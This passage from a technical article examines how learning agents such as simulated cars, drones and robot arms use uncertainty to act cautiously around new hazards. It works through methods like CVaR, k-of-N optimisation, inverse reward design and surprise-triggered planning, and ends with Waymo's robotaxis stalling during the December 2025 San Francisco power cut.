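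The team also combined the learned policy with a planner. Ten times a second, the planner simulates about a thousand short flights and looks for controls that keep the estimated risk of breaking a safety limit low. This system's success rate fell from 90 to 76 percent. It was instructed to keep away from anything the depth camera detected, so it didn't have to recognise the bar as new.

A planner that used a map of the room but no learned values also succeeded in 76 percent of the rooms with the bar. Learning therefore did not improve the success rate in those rooms, although the combined system's successful flights averaged lower on the measure that its planner tries to minimise.

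Polevoy and colleagues also tested a physical model car on 20 obstacle courses. The car's networks had trained only in simulation, which lacked the real room's walls and sensor noise. The learned policy completed 17 courses and broke a safety limit on three. With the planner, the car completed 19 and got stuck on one.

They then used networks trained for a car with the wrong distance between its axles. The learned policy completed 14 courses and broke a limit on six. With the planner, the car completed 16 and got stuck on four, again without breaking a limit.

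The table compares the tests with a new hazard or new conditions. For the model car, the collision column also includes other breaches of its safety limits.

| Hazard | Agent | Collisions | Successes | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle on a highway | DQN | Collided | None | Single demonstration |
| Stopped vehicle on a highway | Ensemble with rule | None | Braked in time | Single demonstration |
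| Car approaching at 55 m/s | DQN | Collided | None | Single demonstration |
| Car approaching at 55 m/s | Ensemble with rule | None | Let the car pass | Single demonstration |
| Cross traffic at up to 20 m/s | Ensemble without rule | Some | Not reported | 100 per speed |
| Cross traffic at up to 20 m/s | Ensemble with rule | Most avoided | Not reported | 100 per speed |
| Obstacle that stops cooperating | Dropout ensemble | More | Not reported | 200 |
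| Obstacle that stops cooperating | Bayesian recurrent network | Fewer | Not reported | 200 |
| Unfamiliar roundabouts | One imitation model | Not separate | 20% | 50 |
| Unfamiliar roundabouts | Ensemble, lowest score | Not separate | 42% | 50 |
| Horizontal bar, simulated drone | Learned policy | Not separate | 46% | 100 |
| Horizontal bar, simulated drone | Learned policy with planner | Not separate | 76% | 100 |
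| Real room, model car | Learned policy | 15% | 85% | 20 |
| Real room, model car | Learned policy with planner | 0% | 95% | 20 |
| Real room, wrong axle distance | Learned policy | 30% | 70% | 20 |
| Real room, wrong axle distance | Learned policy with planner | 0% | 80% | 20 |

Several of these differences rest on few trials. For the model car, a difference of three breaches to none in 20 runs could easily be chance, but six to none probably isn't. After 20 runs without a breach, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. The 50 roundabout runs cover only five road layouts. The highway demonstrations show that the rule can prevent a crash, but a rule that worked only half the time would have a 50 percent chance of passing any one of them.

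## What must an agent do with its uncertainty to avoid the hazard?

In the driving simulations by Hoel and colleagues, disagreement between networks prevented crashes only because a separate rule rejected uncertain actions and triggered braking if none was left. An agent can also turn uncertainty into caution by judging each action by how it would turn out in a bad case, doubting its own reward function, asking for help, or starting to plan when its surprise is high.

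### Judging an action by a bad case

In the crossing example, waiting always earns 15 points, and crossing earns more on average only if the crash probability is below 1/9. A car whose belief about that probability is Beta(1, 19) crosses, because the mean is 0.05. A more cautious car could use the 95th percentile of the same belief, a value that the true crash probability has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. For a Beta(1, b) distribution, this percentile is

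1 − 0.05^(1/b)

With b = 19, that is 0.146. At this risk, crossing earns 20 − 45 × 0.146, or about 13.4 points, so the car waits. It has the same beliefs as before and differs only in how it uses them.

| Belief about crossing now | Mean | 95th percentile | Choice by the mean | Choice by the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Beta(1, 1001) | 0.001 | 0.003 | Cross | Cross |
| Separate, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.95 | Wait | Wait |
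| Separate, Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 0.146 | Cross | Wait |
| Separate, Beta(50, 950) | 0.05 | 0.062 | Cross | Cross |

The last two beliefs have the same mean, but the last one is based on far more experience, and only the cautious rule treats them differently. The rule doesn't help the car that pools all green lights, because that car is wrongly certain that crossing is safe, so even the bad cases it considers look harmless.

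This caution also slows learning. Starting from a uniform prior, a car that uses the mean crosses after eight safe crossings in front of pedestrians, while a car that uses the 95th percentile needs 25. If the more cautious car waits every time, it never gets those 25 crossings and may wait forever even where crossing is safe. Its designer would have to supply the experience, for example from a simulator or from human drivers.

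A percentile also doesn't reflect how bad the cases beyond it are. A common alternative, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages over all those cases. Under Beta(1, 19), the crash probability averages 0.19 in the worst 5 percent of cases, and crossing then earns about 11.5 points.

### The worst k of N guesses

For a task with many steps, an agent can approximate CVaR by sampling. In k-of-N robust optimisation, it draws N possible reward functions from its belief and finds the k under which its current policy does worst. It then shifts its policy towards actions that do better under the average of those k, and repeats with new draws. If k equals N, the agent optimises for the ordinary average, and a smaller k makes it more cautious.

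Suppose the crossing car draws 20 crash probabilities from Beta(1, 19). The highest draw is about 0.17 on average, so a car that acts on the highest draw alone (1-of-20) waits. A car that acts on the average of the ten highest (10-of-20) crosses, because that average is only about 0.08.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a driving gridworld much like the jaywalker problem. The car drives on a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. It earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only on the shoulders. In the test they also appeared on the road, so the car met a new combination of familiar things. It could see two spaces ahead but drive at a speed of three, fast enough to hit something it had not yet seen.

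The car's belief consisted of 2,000 networks trained to predict the reward. Cars that optimised for the average almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. As k decreased, the cars drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often, and hit them at lower speeds.

The networks had no data on hitting an obstacle on the road, but some extended the penalty from the shoulder to the road. With k = 1, a few such networks are enough. If 10 percent of the networks predict the penalty, a draw of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 percent do, the chance is 18 percent, and if none do, the car has no reason to slow down. This method would not help an ensemble whose members all generalise the same way, like the three-weight cars that all sped up towards the jaywalker.

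The experiment took about 835 hours of processor time, nearly all of it to train the networks, even though its world had very few states. The method also assumes that the agent knows how the world changes from one state to the next and is uncertain only about rewards. At the crossing, the car would need to know in advance how long the pedestrian will stay on the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect the problem to be much harder when the agent is uncertain about how the world changes, because it might then need policies that depend on its whole history.

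### Doubting the reward

A designer can also forget to include a hazard in the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition. The paper assumes that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world, so the reward is informative about situations that occurred there and much less informative about anything else.

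Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass or lava cells on a path. The agent works out the average feature counts φ that the designed reward leads to in the training world. It then gives each possible set of true weights w a probability proportional to

prior(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w·φ is the training behaviour's score under w, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights under which any behaviour would score well. Under one of the paper's approximations, the agent acts as if it had watched β demonstrations of the training behaviour and infers what the demonstrator wanted.

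Doubt about the reward changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent also uses a cautious decision rule. If the training world has no lava, every path there has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava then affects neither w·φ nor Z(w), so the agent's belief about it stays at the prior. Suppose the agent considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and a path across one lava cell saves 4 points. The shortcut gains 4 points on average, so an agent that maximises the average drives into the lava. In the worst case the shortcut loses 6 points, so a cautious agent that judges each path by its worst case goes round.

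Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Lava appears only in the test. In the simpler versions, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it gets only raw sensor readings, with no built-in lava detector. In the paper's example, a robot that took its reward literally drove through the lava, while one using inverse reward design avoided it. The paper reports substantially better results overall with inverse reward design.

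Another test is closer to the jaywalker case. Two sensors always agreed in training, and the designed reward relied on only one of them. In the test, some cells had readings that matched the target on one sensor and grass on the other. The literal robot went to those cells. The other robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it chose a target on which both agreed. A car that had seen pedestrians only together with red lights could treat those two cues the same way.

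In the jaywalker experiment, however, the reward function penalised hitting a pedestrian whatever the colour of the light, so it was not at fault. Inverse reward design would be more useful for a hazard like the fallen tree, if the car's sensors detected it.

The main drawback is that the agent also avoids harmless new things. A robot that has never encountered sand is as uncertain about it as about lava. How much the agent avoids depends on how the designer defines the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including the worst reward for each state and the worst reward for a whole path. Suppose one candidate reward values sand at +5 and gravel at −5, and another reverses these values. A path that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, so it looks acceptable if the agent takes the worst reward for the whole path. If the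 agent takes the worst reward for each cell instead, the path scores −10, even though neither candidate gives it that total.

### Asking for help

An agent that doesn't know what to do can ask someone who does, but maximising the average reward gives it little reason to. Suppose the car with the Beta(1, 19) belief could learn the exact crash probability before deciding. The answer would change its decision only if the probability turned out to be above 1/9. There is an 11 percent chance of that, and waiting would then save the car 2 points on average. Learning the answer would therefore raise its average reward by about 0.21 points, so if the penalty for asking is larger than that, the car crosses without asking.

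A car that judges actions by their bad cases has even less reason to give up reward to ask whether crossing is safe. In those cases, the answer would be that crossing is too dangerous, and the car would have waited without asking. Designers who want an agent to ask therefore usually need to add a separate rule or make asking attractive in itself.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues did the latter. Their agent looked at pictures of handwritten digits and earned 1 point for naming the right one. It could also choose an eleventh action, which they describe as asking for help, and always earn 0.25 points. They then showed it pictures of clothing. An agent that used a single network's estimates asked for help with less than 2 percent of them. It named a digit whenever at least one of its ten estimates for the digits exceeded 0.25, which often happens when a network is given an unfamiliar picture.

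The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing pictures and 68 percent of the letter pictures. The letters it named without asking mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". The networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for asking, because asking had earned that for every training picture. But their predictions differed about which digit a shoe might be, and for each digit, at least a few networks predicted a low reward.

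These figures are for an agent that optimised its policy for one picture at a time. When it optimised for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help with only 29 percent of them. In this second case, the algorithm picked the networks that did worst over the whole collection, and a network that is pessimistic about one shoe may be optimistic about another.

Caution also led the 1-of-20 agent to name fewer ordinary digits correctly. Working on one picture at a time, it asked for help with 2.8 percent of them and named 96.9 percent correctly, compared with 99.4 percent for the agent that used the average. Raising the reward for help to 0.5 increased the 1-of-20 agent's requests to 7.6 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced them almost to zero.

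The agent also had to learn that help was reliable. When the team added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 600 pictures, more cautious settings no longer made the agent ask for help more often. In another version, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it then carried a penalty. In those cases the cautious agents never asked, and instead named digits for which a mistake carried a smaller penalty.

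The simulated help arrived instantly, so the agent didn't have to act before receiving it. At the crossing, a person would have no time to answer before the collision, so the car would have to brake before asking for help.

### Planning when surprised

The active inference car that Hashash and colleagues tested starts its planner when its rescaled surprise passes 0.2, which happens for any event with a probability below about 59 percent. The rescaled surprise is θ = 1 − exp(−Ω S), where S, the surprise, is the negative natural logarithm of the event's probability and Ω is 0.425. It is 0.04 for an event with a probability of 90 percent, 0.26 for 50 percent and 0.86 for 1 percent.

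Once the planner is running, the car changes the probability of each action a:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−γ θ Q_S(a))

Q_S(a) is the planner's estimate of the surprise that will follow action a, and γ is the weight given to the planner, set to 0.5. When θ is close to 0, the exponential is close to 1 and the old policy hardly changes.

Suppose the old policy gives speeding up a probability of 0.4 and holding speed and slowing down 0.3 each, and θ is 0.29, its peak in the published run. If Q_S is 5 lower for slowing down than for either other action, the probability of slowing down rises only from 0.30 to 0.47. The difference has to be about 21 for that probability to reach 0.90.

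Expected surprise alone doesn't measure danger, though. The paper first defines it as the entropy of the predicted observations, which measures how unpredictable they are. A certain crash and a certain stop both have an entropy of 0, whereas a manoeuvre with a 50 percent chance of a crash has an entropy of 0.69. A car that minimised only entropy could prefer the certain crash to the risky manoeuvre.

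Preferences solve this problem. In the version the car uses, the planner scores each plan by how far its predicted outcomes are from a preferred distribution, and adds a term for ambiguous observations. If the preferred distribution gives a crash a probability of 0.001, a plan that certainly crashes scores 6.9 on distance, and a plan that certainly avoids the crash scores about 0.001. The planner favors plans with low scores, so the car brakes. The designer must therefore specify in advance that crashes are bad, as with a reward function.

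The published algorithm may also override the old policy more completely than the formula implies. It is meant to move the old policy towards the planner's policy until the distance between them has shrunk by the fraction θ, which peaks at 29 percent. But the update step in the paper's equations replaces the old policy entirely. If the program follows those equations, θ only switches the planner on and off. Full replacement would fit the perfect test score better than a partial adjustment, because a car with even a 3 percent chance of moving off at each step would stay still for eight steps in only 78 percent of runs.

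### The trigger in a noisy world

A fixed limit on surprise becomes a problem as the agent observes more of the world. If features are independent, the probability of a whole observation is the product of their probabilities, so surprise grows with every feature the car observes. The table applies the published settings to a world where each feature takes its usual value 90 percent of the time.

| Number of features | Probability that all take their usual values | θ in that case | Share of steps that start the planner |
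|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.16 | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | just over 0.20 | 100% |

With five features, even the most ordinary observation starts the planner, so it runs at every step. The method would then save no computation, and the planner would take over in familiar traffic, where the trained policy may drive better. The car in the experiment avoided this because its state had only four parts, and it largely controlled two of them, distance and speed.

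Raising the limit only partly solves the problem, because the right level would depend on how many features the car observes and how noisy they are. Hashash and colleagues note that in the brain, arousal, attention and experience seem to adjust the equivalent threshold.

Another option is to compare the surprise of an observation with the expected surprise under the model. In the five-feature world, the expected surprise is 1.63. An observation with only usual values has a surprise of 0.53, well below that, so it would not raise an alarm. A pedestrian with a probability of 0.001 under the model adds 6.9 by itself. This correction removes the aleatoric part of the signal, but a harmless but surprising observation can still start the planner.

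### When braking on an alarm is worth it

Each of these methods will sometimes make the car stop when there is no hazard. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the alarms are right and how many points a stop loses. In the crossing example, waiting earns 5 points less than a safe crossing, so braking on an alarm is worthwhile only if more than one in nine alarms would otherwise have ended in a crash.

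Detectors can fall far short of that. If a jaywalker is present in one of every 1,000 time steps, only about 0.7 percent of the alarms from the best detector that Mittag and colleagues compared would be real. A car that maximised its average reward should therefore ignore the alarm. Even if ignoring a real alarm always led to a crash, braking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a crash were at least 660 points instead of 25.

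In real traffic, such a ratio is reasonable. A penalty of 660 points equals about 130 unnecessary waits, and most people would accept far more delays than that to prevent a death. The low penalty in the simulations therefore makes the case for caution look weaker than it is. But the calculation assumes that stopping causes only a short delay, which is false if the car behind is too close to brake in time or the stopped car blocks an ambulance.

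Where stopping is dangerous, the agent needs a different fallback action. Shithil and Liu, for example, gave their robot arms a recovery controller, a second learned policy trained on recordings of people steering the arm back from near-failures. Their system had between 13.4 and 57.1 percent fewer unsafe events than earlier methods that also use a recovery policy.

Someone has to foresee the kinds of failure before recording the demonstrations, and Shithil and Liu don't claim that their system can rule out violations. Training also rewards the recovery policy only for lowering the predicted risk and ignores how uncertain that prediction is. In a new situation, the system may detect that the main policy is unreliable and switch to a recovery policy that has no relevant experience either.

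### The San Francisco power cut

Such stops can obstruct other traffic, as happened when a power cut stranded Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of the taxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross, and that drivers had to swerve around those stuck in the middle of intersections.

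Hashash and colleagues cite the incident as an example of AI failing in an unforeseen situation. Waymo gives a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It says its cars already treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check before crossing. The outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

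By Waymo's account, the cars could choose the right action, and the failure came from their requests for help. Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the delays, and as the operator it has an interest in how people see the incident. Still, such a backlog can easily arise. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 17 people can keep up. If an outage raises the rate to ten requests per car, even 30 people could answer only 1,800 of the 10,000 requests in the first hour, leaving 8,200 waiting. Staffing based on ordinary days fails in an outage because the same event makes every car uncertain at once.

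The network that carries the requests can fail at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power outage also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and tow truck operators said they spent hours moving its cars before service resumed. Axios warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews.

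Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. The crossing example also treats cars as independent, because it penalizes a waiting car only for its own delay.

During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park. That is a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car must still be able to drive and find a space. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution and is now revising them to suit a larger fleet. Fewer checks should mean fewer stalled cars, but they also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake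 at an intersection where something besides the lights is unusual.
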